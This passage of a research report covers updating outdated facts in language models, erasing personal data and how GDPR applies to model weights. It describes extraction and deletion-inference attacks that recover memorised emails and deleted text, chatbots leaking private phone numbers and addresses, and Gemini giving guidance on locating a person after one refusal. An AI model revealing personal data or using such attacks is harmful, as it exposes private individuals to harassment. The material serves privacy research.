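Here θ_old is the copy's weights, and λ sets how much to subtract. The model then goes through ordinary training on the new facts. The original experiments favoured this method, because the researchers first trained the test models on the old facts for three passes to make sure the models had learned them. The forgetting step could therefore undo a very recent change. Facts learned in pre-training may be harder to subtract.

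*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares F-Learning with MEMIT, ordinary training through LoRA (a small set of added weights), and its own method, CoRSA. Without erasing the old answer first, CoRSA trains the model on the new answer while also teaching it to rate that answer above the old one, and looks for weight settings that later changes are less likely to disrupt. The table gives the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The middle three columns show how often the model still gave the old answer to reworded questions from three standard collections.

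| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | MMLU score afterwards (71.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 70.5–71.5 |
| MEMIT | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 55.1–58.8 |
| F-Learning | 7.1% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 58.3–60.2 |
| CoRSA | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 70.8–71.5 |

Erasing first helped, as F-Learning left fewer old answers than LoRA in all three collections, by 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points. But it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by 11 to 13 points, while LoRA lowered them by about one point at most. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, F-Learning's drop was smaller, at 3 to 5 points. Developers would rarely accept that much collateral forgetting for such a small reduction in old answers, and CoRSA removed more of them with almost no drop in the MMLU score.

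On the reworded CounterFact questions, most answers were neither the old fact nor the new one. The LoRA-trained Qwen model gave the new answer 25% of the time, the old one 10%, and something else about 65%. F-Learning's figures were 29% for the new answer and 7% for the old one, which leaves about the same share of other answers. Suppressing the old fact does little for a model that has not learned the new one well enough to answer reworded questions about it.

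Some old answers that had seemed to be gone also came back when Nguyen and colleagues trained the edited models on a second collection of facts. This happened in 17.1% of cases for LoRA, 12.7% for MEMIT, 10.5% for F-Learning and 7.7% for CoRSA. In the Llama model, however, the rate was lower for MEMIT (6.4%) than for F-Learning (8.3%). Both models had evidently kept the old facts in some form, including those that F-Learning was supposed to have erased.

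The benchmarks provide only limited evidence about outdated facts. CounterFact replaces true statements with false ones, so the "outdated" answer is often still correct. One edit, for example, places Mozambique in Antarctica. A true answer supported by thousands of documents may be harder to replace in a model than the name of a former chief executive.

### Facts that depend on the changed fact

When Amazon changed its chief executive, the answer to "Where did Amazon's chief executive go to university?" changed too. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. A method that edits one fact in a model may not update the related answers, and the model can then contradict itself.

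Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, found contradictions even within single answers. After a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, its answer would give Rome as the location, then deny this and return to Paris. On one set of edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this happened in 24% of cases with MEMIT and 47% with a form of LoRA, counting both ordinary questions and harder ones that offered both answers. With MEMIT, the model correctly answered only 10% of questions that required combining two facts.

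To check whether damage from editing caused the contradictions, the researchers took an unedited Qwen model and forced its answer to begin with the new fact. The model then contradicted that fact 95.6% of the time. When they supplied a short story that explained the change, such as a treaty under which workers dismantled the tower and rebuilt it in Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%. They then trained models to produce such explanations without being given the story. On edits that reflect real changes, these models contradicted themselves as little as 0.5% of the time, compared with up to 33.7% for older methods.

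The results for real changes are the relevant ones here, because a model that denies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has no serious fault. Those results favour keeping the old fact. An explanation of how a fact changed has to mention both the old and the new versions, and "Jassy took over when Bezos stepped down" also answers the question of who ran Amazon in 2019.

Ripple effects fail for a simpler reason if the model does not learn the edited fact. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented a consistent set of events for the years 2030 to 2035, including a football World Cup, typhoons and elections. Because the events are fictional, little in the training text contradicts them. The researchers gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model 542 facts about these events, then tested it on the facts themselves, chains of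 about three facts, and likely consequences, such as how a flood would affect insurance premiums.

| Method | Direct questions | Chains of facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.7% | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| MEMIT | 11.0% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| 32 relevant facts in the prompt | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| Synapse | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| Synapse with 10 facts in the prompt | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

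In Synapse, the researchers' own method, a stronger model writes news articles about the events and pairs of good and bad answers to questions about them, and the smaller model trains on both. Some of the good answers include reasoning from one fact to the next, which may be why the method does so well on questions about consequences. ROME and MEMIT failed even the direct questions. Competition from old answers is unlikely to explain that failure, and erasing the old facts beforehand would not have prevented it.

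### Editing that keeps both answers

PRISM Edit, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, aims at the result that both of the Amazon questions call for. It accepts that the edited layer cannot tell one date from another and relies on later layers, which combine the subject with the date in the question. In place of a value that produces one answer, it searches for a single value that works in three situations:

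δ* = the δ that minimises L_new + 2·L_old + 2·L_bare + Ω(δ)

L_new is the error on the new answer when the question has a recent date, L_old is the error on the old answer when the question has an earlier date, and L_bare is the error on the new answer when the question has no date. In a smaller trial on 100 facts, leaving out L_bare cut accuracy on undated questions from 74% to 39%, so the target has to explicitly include the new answer as the default.

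Huang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 real changes recorded in Wikidata, using an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They had each competing method write both the old and the new fact into the model. AlphaEdit, the strongest competitor, restricts its changes to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged.

| Method | No date, new answer right | Recent date, new answer right | Earlier date, old answer right | Both dated questions right |
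|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.2% | 9.5% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 14.9% | 11.9% | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 34.1% | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 61.7% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% |

The unedited model could give the old answer only 15.7% of the time, so PRISM Edit mostly taught it old answers rather than preserving ones it already knew. This shows that the same weights can hold both old and new answers. But the edited model still got at least one of the two year-specific questions wrong for 63% of the changes. The tests also covered only one old and one new answer per fact, distinguished by year, whereas an office may have had several holders since 2019, including two in the same year.

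### Retrieval and continued training

A developer can also leave the weights alone and supply current facts as text. In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents in an outside store and adds them to the prompt with the question. The developer can then update a fact by adding or changing a document.

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on 506,035 question-and-answer pairs drawn from changes to Wikidata over five months of 2024. Some pairs concern recent events, while others add or correct older facts. The five models tested, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, could not yet answer about 82% of the questions.

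ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE, an editor designed for long sequences of edits, lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model. Retrieval was almost perfect on the original questions and averaged 79% accuracy when the researchers reworded them. The comparison slightly favors retrieval, because the store contained the questions and answers themselves rather than the long documents that a real system would have to search. When a question needed two linked facts, retrieval found both only 10% of the time, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

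Continued training with LoRA performed well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then got worse. Blending the added weights from successive rounds kept performance stable for longer and eventually outperformed both plain LoRA and all the specialised editors. But averaging weights did not reliably reduce forgetting in the benchmark study by Harmon and colleagues, so its value may depend on the kind of training.

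The methods differ in how much time they take and when that time is spent. Huang and colleagues measured 11.7 seconds per changed fact for MEMIT and 5.4 for PRISM Edit. At MEMIT's speed, half a million changes would take more than two months, even if the model still worked after that many edits. The method of Li and colleagues needed 569 seconds for a single edit, or 55 seconds per edit in a batch of 90. Synapse took about 18 hours to generate training material for 542 facts and another 8 hours to train on two high-end processors. Retrieval needs no training but adds time to every answer. In tests by Thede, Roth and colleagues, it at most doubled the time per answer.

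Continued training also tends to erase older facts as a side effect. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained models with 110 to 682 million weights on dated biographies of invented people who change jobs between 2000 and 2024. Some models saw each person's records in date order, and others saw them shuffled. The models trained in date order did well on the latest period and poorly on earlier ones. In date order, neighbouring records nearly always give the same employer for a person, so a model gains almost nothing by attending to the year. Shuffling puts records with different employers close together, so the model has to use the year to tell which employer is correct.

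The date-ordered models forgot the past, but they needed 27 to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. This is perhaps the best evidence that retaining old facts can slow a model's learning of new ones, although the facts were synthetic and the models very small. Zhao and Zhu also describe a way to arrange the training text that keeps stable historical facts while making current ones easy to update, so a model may not have to forget the past to learn new facts quickly.

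### When a document contradicts the weights

Retrieval is useful because models usually follow documents that disagree with what they have learned. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence about a book or film, such as one naming the wrong director, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answers before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models were less likely to abandon well-known facts. In that second setup, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 85% of obscure facts and 54% of famous ones.

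These were false claims about things that do not change, so they are only a rough guide to how models handle real updates. They still suggest that an old fact in the weights seldom stops a model from using a new document, which removes one reason to erase the old fact. They also show that a wrong document can easily override a right answer.

An outdated document can mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform rules where official sources show that the accepted answer has reversed. Supplying an outdated document turned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's from right to wrong. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials.

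Putting a date on the old document helped only modestly, because the date alone doesn't show whether a rule from 2019 still applies. When the prompt included the date the old evidence stopped applying, the larger models almost always switched to the right answer. The end date in the five-part record of a fact provides the same information. A developer could instead delete the old document from the store, but then the model would have no source for answering questions about what the rule was in 2019.

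## Should a model forget personal data?

A model that has learned two names for Amazon's chief executive can keep both and give the newer one by default. This compromise does not work for a correct home address, because there is no newer address to give instead, and the person who lives there may not want a model to give theirs to anyone.

The case for erasing personal data is strongest when a model has memorised a private detail that few people could otherwise find, such as a telephone number. It is weaker for conduct that many newspapers have reported. Removing training data does little to stop a model from inferring personal traits. Deletion can also leak information, sometimes about people who did not request it.

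### What people can extract from a model

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could query GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recover training text word for word, including personal information. They recovered hundreds of passages, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Later measurements differ widely, mainly because the attackers start with different amounts of information.

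*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, 5,000 times with only an empty email header. On average, each run produced 374 distinct email addresses that appear in the model's training data, in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers checked every address against that collection because a model asked for an address will nearly always write something that looks like one.

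*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models by prompting them with the 200 tokens that come just before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle on a web page. GPT-J, which had trained on these pages, correctly supplied 15% of 4,695 email addresses and 17% of 3,000 phone numbers. A newer Llama model with 3 billion weights supplied 7% and 13%. However, an attacker who has those 200 tokens probably has the page as well. When the researchers reworded the English prompts, the models supplied a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles. Faithful translation made less difference to models trained in many languages. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights supplied 59 to 69% as many email addresses when the prompts were translated into French, Italian, Spanish or German.

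Some of these successes may be guesses. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, ran a similar test in 32 languages on models with up to 13 billion weights. The largest model completed only 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. For each one, they measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained:

c = length of the longest string that prompt and answer share / length of the answer

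For email addresses, the overlap between prompt and target (c) averaged 0.90 when the model recovered the address and 0.50 when it failed. A prompt that names Maria Rossi already contains most of maria.rossi@example.com, and some prompts included a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. Among prompts with little overlap, recovery was close to zero in every language.

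This is good evidence that extraction counts overstate memorisation. It is less reassuring about privacy, because a stranger can use a working address regardless of how the model produced it. It also does not explain the Enron addresses, which came from prompts without hints. Counting how often a personal detail appears in the training data is also an unreliable way to find the people at risk. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in whether fine-tuned models memorised a personal detail, although the data were synthetic.

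Outsiders cannot compare a commercial chatbot's answers with its training data, so Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, asked people to judge what GPT-4o produced about them. The 303 participants, all residents of the European Union, gave their names and chose traits from a list of 50. GPT-4o's top guess was right 45% of the time. Accuracy was highest for traits like sex (94%) and native language (77%), which can often be guessed from a name, but the model got only 2 of 44 dates of birth right and none of the nine medical conditions or four phone numbers. For famous people, at least 83% of the dates of birth it gave were right.

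Even the 45% may be too high. The prompts included the first two letters of the correct answer, mixed with about 20 random letter pairs. Every random pair contained a vowel, so "bl" could appear only when an answer such as "blue" was correct. This clue weakens the evidence from GPT-4o's success with less common eye colours, which Staufer and Morehouse take as a sign that it was not simply guessing the most common one.

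Journalists and incident trackers have recorded more serious disclosures. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) reports that xAI's chatbot gave out private individuals' home addresses, phone numbers and emails in response to simple queries. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter obtained his own address and phone number, both out of date. Both chatbots can search the web, so the information may have come from there rather than from the models' weights.

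### Private facts, false statements and guesses

Removing training data works best when the problem is that a model repeats a true private fact. As with the town councillor's address, the developer has to find every page that contains the fact, or else remove or suppress the fact itself.

A false statement may have no source to remove. In June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a user a private individual's phone number as the contact for a train company, according to OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported a similar case in November 2026, in which a Spanish engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months from people looking for pharmacies and other businesses. If a model memorised such a number from a web page, removing the page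 may help. If it made up a number that happened to be real, there is nothing in the training data to delete, but the developer could block the number or have the chatbot look up the correct one. A model that invents a criminal conviction creates the same problem and does more harm.

Models can also infer personal details that nobody has told them. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes research in which they infer people's location, age, income and sex from text that does not state them. Retraining without a person's data would leave most of this ability intact, because the model learned from everyone else how wording correlates with age, or surnames with nationality. It can make these guesses even if the memorisation score of that person's own pages is close to zero. A developer who wants to prevent them has to restrict what the model will infer about people, or at least make it label its guesses.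 There is also no sharp line between inference and invention. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts a model's claims about a user into those the user stated, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. A stereotyped guess about somebody's religion does not depend on a document about that person, whether or not the guess is true.

### The argument for erasure

The moral argument for erasing personal data has four premises: people have a claim to control information about themselves, a model can spread that information to many users, people can withdraw consent to its use, and removing the information reduces harm.

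Many people accept the first premise. In Staufer and Morehouse's study, 72% of participants wanted popular models to erase or correct personal data about them, although they considered only 4% of the answers a privacy violation. Fewer than 3% had tested their phone number or a medical condition, two of the details that people in a related survey worried about most. Several participants explained their preference by saying that the data was theirs. But ownership is a poor basis for the claim because facts about people are often shared. A marriage concerns two people, and the victim of an assault has as much right to talk about it as the attacker has to want it forgotten. Harm is a better basis. The councillor has a strong claim because she has good reason to fear strangers at her door and hardly anyone needs a chatbot to tell them where she lives. Her claim would be weaker if other people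 had a serious use for the information.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. GPT-4o revealed little about most private individuals that a stranger could not have guessed from their names, and many successful extractions required text that only someone with the original page would have. But a low rate can still affect many people. A model that could complete 1% of ten million email addresses would expose 100,000 of them. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on 200 people and found more memorisation in larger models and for people with a greater presence on the web. A chatbot can also give a person's phone number to someone looking for a pharmacy, so personal details can reach people who never searched for them.

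Consent is the least satisfactory premise, because most people whose details are in web text never gave any. As Staufer and Morehouse note, people shared some of this material by accident, temporarily or with different expectations of privacy. People who were never asked have at least as strong a complaint as someone who agreed and then changed their mind. Chatbot users who allow training on their conversations did consent, and one could compare them to a person who gives a newspaper interview and cannot recall the printed copies. The comparison suits open models, which anyone can download and keep, better than hosted chatbots, whose models the developer still runs and could change.

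The fourth premise has experimental support. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on a collection of texts, then repeated that training without a tenth of them. Given the first half of each removed passage, the original model completed 38.4% of the passages word for word, and the second model completed 1.3%. So removing texts from the training data can greatly reduce repetition, provided somebody knows what to remove. Staufer points out that erasure methods usually assume somebody does, but a person who requests erasure may not know what the model has learned about them.

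### Objections to erasing personal data

Some critics object that much of this information was never secret. Gizmodo points to the phone book, which gave every household in an American city a nearly complete list of its residents' numbers and addresses. But a harmless detail can become dangerous when combined with another. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) reports interviews about doxxing, the publication of someone's identifying details so that others can harass them, on Chinese social media. Participants did not consider it doxxing when their old posts merely resurfaced. The harm came when someone linked those posts to a newly disclosed name or contact detail. A chatbot that has both can combine them in one answer.

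This reply justifies removing the councillor's address but not her voting record, which her constituents need to hold her to account. Other people have an interest in knowing about a person's conduct in public office, published court judgments and professional discipline, and that interest will often outweigh the person's wish for privacy.

People could also use erasure to hide misconduct. A builder convicted of defrauding customers might ask the model's developer to remove every trace of the case, and a government might use the same procedure against its critics. Readers can still find an article in the newspaper's archive after a search engine drops the link, but a model's users see only a fluent answer, with no sign that anything is missing.

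How serious this danger is depends on the method. Removing the influence of one page hardly affects what a model knows about a scandal that hundreds of other pages describe, so it would be a poor tool for a censor. Concept removal and suppression would be much more effective. But a fraud that only one local newspaper reported may look exactly like the councillor's address in the training data, since both can be rare facts with high memorisation scores. No technical test can determine which of them the public ought to know, so a person has to judge, preferably not an employee of a company that saves money by agreeing to every request. Restricting erasure to things like contact details and medical information would avoid most of these disputes, but it would leave someone with a minor conviction from thirty years ago without a remedy.

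A further objection is that the same facts are still on the web. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, describes asking Google's Gemini for someone's home address. The chatbot refused, but after one more question it gave instructions for physically locating a person. In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), researchers had AI agents compile profiles of scholars, chosen because so much reliable information about them is public. Erasing a scholar's employer from the weights would achieve little if the agent can read the university's website.

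The objection is right that erasure is often insufficient and that the first step should usually be to have the page taken down. But erasure can still help, because once the page is gone, the model may be the easiest remaining place to find the address, and a downloaded model can reveal it offline.

Finally, erasing one person's data can change how a model answers questions about them, even though the data is a tiny part of the training text. Removing the only page that gives the councillor's address would hardly change the model's general ability, but the model would almost never give the address again. Cost is a stronger objection, since retraining a large model to remove one address would be far too expensive.

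### How deletion can reveal what was deleted

Suppose a company publishes its total payroll, and the figure falls from £400,000 to £352,000 when Alice has her record deleted. Anyone who has seen both totals can work out that she earned £48,000, which they couldn't have learned from either total alone.

Deleting personal data from a model can itself leak information about that data. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) found that comparing a model before and after a deletion made it easier to tell whether a particular record had been in the original training data. The loss of privacy was especially large for models that generalise well, probably because they treat examples they were trained on much like new ones, and so reveal little until there is a second version to compare. Gao and colleagues reconstructed deleted records in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance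 in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022), with successful attacks on several kinds of model, including language models.

Wu and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether full retraining would prevent this. Their attacker has the first half of a deleted passage and access to both models. For each possible next word, let p_old and p_new be the probabilities that the two models assign. The attacker picks the word with the highest score:

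score = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

When w is 2, the attacker ranks words by p_old² / p_new. Suppose the old model gave "Leeds" a probability of 20% and "London" 40%, while the new one gives them 2% and 40%. "Leeds" scores 0.04 / 0.02 = 2, and "London" scores 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4. The old model gave "London" the higher probability, but the fall in the probability of "Leeds" suggests that "Leeds" was in the deleted text. The attacker also ignores words that had an extremely low probability under the old model, to avoid producing nonsense.

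The table shows the share of deleted passages that the attacker completed word for word on two standard collections.

| Model and collection | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, MUSE | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, MUSE | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Phi-1.5, TOFU | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, TOFU | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

Deletion protected people well against anyone who had only the new model. It left them less protected against an attacker who had kept the old model, though that attacker could recover many passages even without the deletion.

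*TRACE* (2026) presents an attack that needs the model's weights from before and after the deletion, but not the beginning of the passage. The attacker first compares the numbers that represent each token at the input of the old and new models. A token whose numbers changed probably occurred in the deleted text. The attacker then assembles these tokens into sequences that are likely under the old model and much less likely under the new one. The experiments used erasure methods that require less computation than full retraining. On TOFU, the attack recovered between 61% and 96% of the deleted texts exactly, depending on the model and the erasure method.

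These attacks are most realistic for open models, since a developer cannot make people delete old downloads. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that attackers sometimes cannot obtain both versions. With a hosted model, they would need a leaked copy or, for Wu and colleagues' attack, probabilities saved from earlier queries. Developers often keep old versions for audits or in case an update fails, so they need to restrict access to those copies. According to the survey, mixing the deletion with other changes to the data does not stop the leak.

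Withdrawing the old model may not be enough to protect deleted data if the erasure method keeps internal records. Chourasia and Shah showed in *Forget Unlearning* (2022) that some methods can meet a formal guarantee of unlearning and still reveal the deleted data over several later releases, because those records continue to influence the models.

### How deletion can expose other people

Removing the records that are easiest to attack may not protect everyone, because other records can become vulnerable. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues removed the most exposed training examples and retrained the model, and previously safe examples became vulnerable to the same attack. In one case, this made removal less than a sixth as effective as they had expected. Random noise, the smaller training set, duplicate examples and the model's limited capacity did not explain the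 effect. A possible explanation is that an example is unusual only in comparison with the others, so removing the most unusual ones makes the next most unusual stand out.

*The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) later found the same pattern when it removed three successive layers of exposed examples from the training data of image classifiers. New examples kept becoming exposed, and the classifiers became less accurate. Even if each person's data contributes little, the loss can therefore matter when many people withdraw.

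*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found a similar effect in language models. After researchers removed some email addresses and retrained the model, they could extract others that they had not extracted from the earlier model. Adding personal information also put existing addresses at greater risk, as did further training on similar text, so refusing every deletion request would not keep other people in the training data safe.

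The effect may not occur with every method. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence that combines filtering with differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can change a model. The researchers trained 1,000 models on images of handwritten digits and found no remaining record nearly as exposed as the vulnerable one they had planted. This result is encouraging, but a language model trained on the web is a much harder case.

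*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example how one person's deletion request can expose another person's data. Suppose five people earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, and a website publishes the median, £40,000. The highest earner then has her record deleted. If the website uses the lower of the two middle values for an even number of people, it now publishes £30,000, the salary of someone who did not request a deletion.

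They also prove a more general result about a task they construct. An algorithm can give a useful answer to this task while protecting everyone's privacy, as long as nobody deletes anything. But if the algorithm has to behave as though it were retrained after every deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can delete them one at a time and reconstruct almost all the rest. Nobody has shown that an ordinary language model is this vulnerable, but the proof shows that matching a retrained model, the usual standard for removing data, does not guarantee the privacy of the people whose data remain. Cohen and colleagues propose also requiring that someone who sees the original model and then makes deletion requests learn nothing more about other people than the original model and the deleted records reveal. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) likewise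 separates deletion from privacy, with one guarantee that a model's answers reflect the remaining data and another that its successive releases reveal little about any individual.

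## What do data protection laws require of a trained model?

The town councillor's address may be on a web page, in a developer's training data, in a model's weights and in a chatbot's answers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers the page, the training data and the answers, but regulators disagree about whether it covers the weights. Although France's regulator accepts that weights can contain personal data, it allows a developer to refuse to retrain a model because of the cost. In October 2026, EU governments proposed a similar compromise for sensitive data such as medical details, but it is not yet law.

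### The rights in the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It need not be secret or true, so it includes a phone number from a public website and a criminal conviction that a chatbot made up.

Article 17 gives people the right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, if at least one of six grounds applies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, lists these grounds in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). The examples below are hypothetical.

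| Ground for erasure | How it could arise with a language model |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data | A developer keeps raw chat logs long after training on them |
| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis remains | A user who had allowed training on her chats changes her mind |
| The person successfully objects | The councillor objects to training on the page that gives her address |
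| The controller used the data unlawfully | A developer trained on stolen medical records |
| Another law requires erasure | A national law sets a deadline for deleting a type of record |
| An online service collected a child's data on the basis of consent | A homework chatbot kept a pupil's messages |

A controller can still refuse to erase personal data if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair. The exception for freedom of expression and information would often defeat a request from a builder who wants his recent fraud conviction forgotten, but it would rarely justify giving out a councillor's address.

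Most people named in web text never gave consent that they could withdraw. Developers often rely instead on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a controller use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Under Article 21, a person can object for reasons specific to her situation, and the controller must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. Because the developer has to prove those grounds, objecting is the councillor's most promising route to erasure.

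Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The accuracy principle in Article 5 applies even if nobody complains. It requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. By that standard, a model should stop naming Jeff Bezos as Amazon's current chief executive, but it may still say that he held the post in 2019.

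### Do the weights contain personal data?

These rights apply to the model itself only if its weights contain personal data. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model's weights do not. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and learns statistical relations between them, and that neither the tokens nor these relations contain information about a particular person. It also argued that recovering training text may take too much effort to count as a realistic way to identify anyone.

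The authority concluded that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. People could ask for a chatbot's inputs and outputs to be corrected or erased, but not the model itself. Unlawful training would not, by itself, make it unlawful for another organisation to use the finished model.

The argument about tokens is weak. An encrypted medical file describes the patient to anyone with the key, even though no single byte does. The planted biographies described earlier show that a model can similarly reveal a biography to an attacker with the right prompt. The argument about effort is stronger, since many extraction attacks work only for someone who probably already has the original page.

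In December 2024, the EDPB took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024. It held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it (quoted in *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026). Authorities therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that the data of anyone included in training could be extracted from the model, and very unlikely that a user could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

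The model that usually gives the councillor's address would fail this test. One retrained without the page would probably pass with respect to her data, but it could still fail because of someone else's, since the test covers everyone in the training data. The Board also disagreed with Hamburg about unlawful training, which in its view can make later use of the model unlawful unless the developer has properly anonymised the model.

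AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended California's consumer privacy law to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. This test, based on what a system can output, goes further than Hamburg's position, but it would help the councillor less than she might expect. California's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the consumer herself, and the law excludes much publicly available information. An address that a crawler copied from a public website may fall outside the right for both reasons.

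The Board's approach fits the technical evidence best, because memorisation varies so much between people and between models. But it is hard to apply. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to test it against attacks that keep improving, and a person who disputes this can usually test only the chatbot.

### Finding one person in a model

Before erasing anything, a controller has to find out what the model has stored about the person making the request. Grasshoff and colleagues report that the CNIL, the French data protection authority, wants controllers to do this by examining the model itself. The training data is a poor guide, because a model memorises only some of it and can also generate false information.

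Developers can estimate how much a model leaks by planting random strings called canaries in the training data and later trying to extract them. This measures the model's general tendency to leak, but not whether it leaks information about the councillor. Only whoever controls the training can use this method, and she may have sent her request to a company that only runs the model.

A controller might therefore reply that it cannot identify her in the model and has to refuse. The CNIL's guidance seems to allow this in most cases, since it says that finding a particular person in a model does not generally seem possible today. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that developers could use this as a loophole. They also think Article 11 may prevent searching, because they read it as prohibiting controllers from processing extra information only to identify someone. But the article says only that controllers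 are not obliged to do so, and it restores people's rights if they supply the information that identifies them. The councillor could send a prompt and the answer containing her address. That would not reveal everything the model has memorised about her, but it would make it hard for the developer to claim that it could find nothing.

### Which measures would satisfy a request?

Grasshoff and colleagues compared the technical options with the rights to erasure and rectification. The table summarises their assessment.

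| Measure | Erasure | Rectification | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Widely considered the most compliant option | The same, using corrected data | Very high cost |
| Exact unlearning | The model behaves as if it had never had the data | Erase, then teach the correct fact | The model may perform worse |
| Approximate unlearning | Weakens the data's influence but may leave traces | Erase, then teach the correct fact | No standard way to verify the result |
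| Filtering inputs or outputs | Leaves the data in the weights | Leaves the error in the weights | Users can get round the filter |

They do not cover the right to object. Leaving a page out of future training would honour an objection in future models, but applying the objection to the existing model raises the same problems as an erasure request.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person can demand full retraining. Juliussen and colleagues, whom Grasshoff and colleagues quote, argue that Article 17 provides a legal basis for such a request because retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee. The CNIL says that retraining is very expensive and that a controller may in principle reject the request, partly because the law must also respect a company's freedom to conduct its business.

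The text of Article 17 supports Juliussen and colleagues, because cost is not among its exceptions. Neighbouring rules in the GDPR, such as the duty to tell other organisations about an erasure, do take account of cost or effort, which suggests that the drafters could have done the same here. But a literal reading would require a developer to retrain an entire model each time one person made a valid request, and controllers normally have one month to respond, or three for complex or numerous requests. The CNIL's reading is more workable, but it makes requests easier to refuse for larger and more expensive models, and larger models tend to memorise more.

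A cheaper erasure method may conflict with the GDPR's own principles of accuracy and fairness if it makes a model less accurate, or makes it work worse for some groups of people than for others. The EU's AI Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy.

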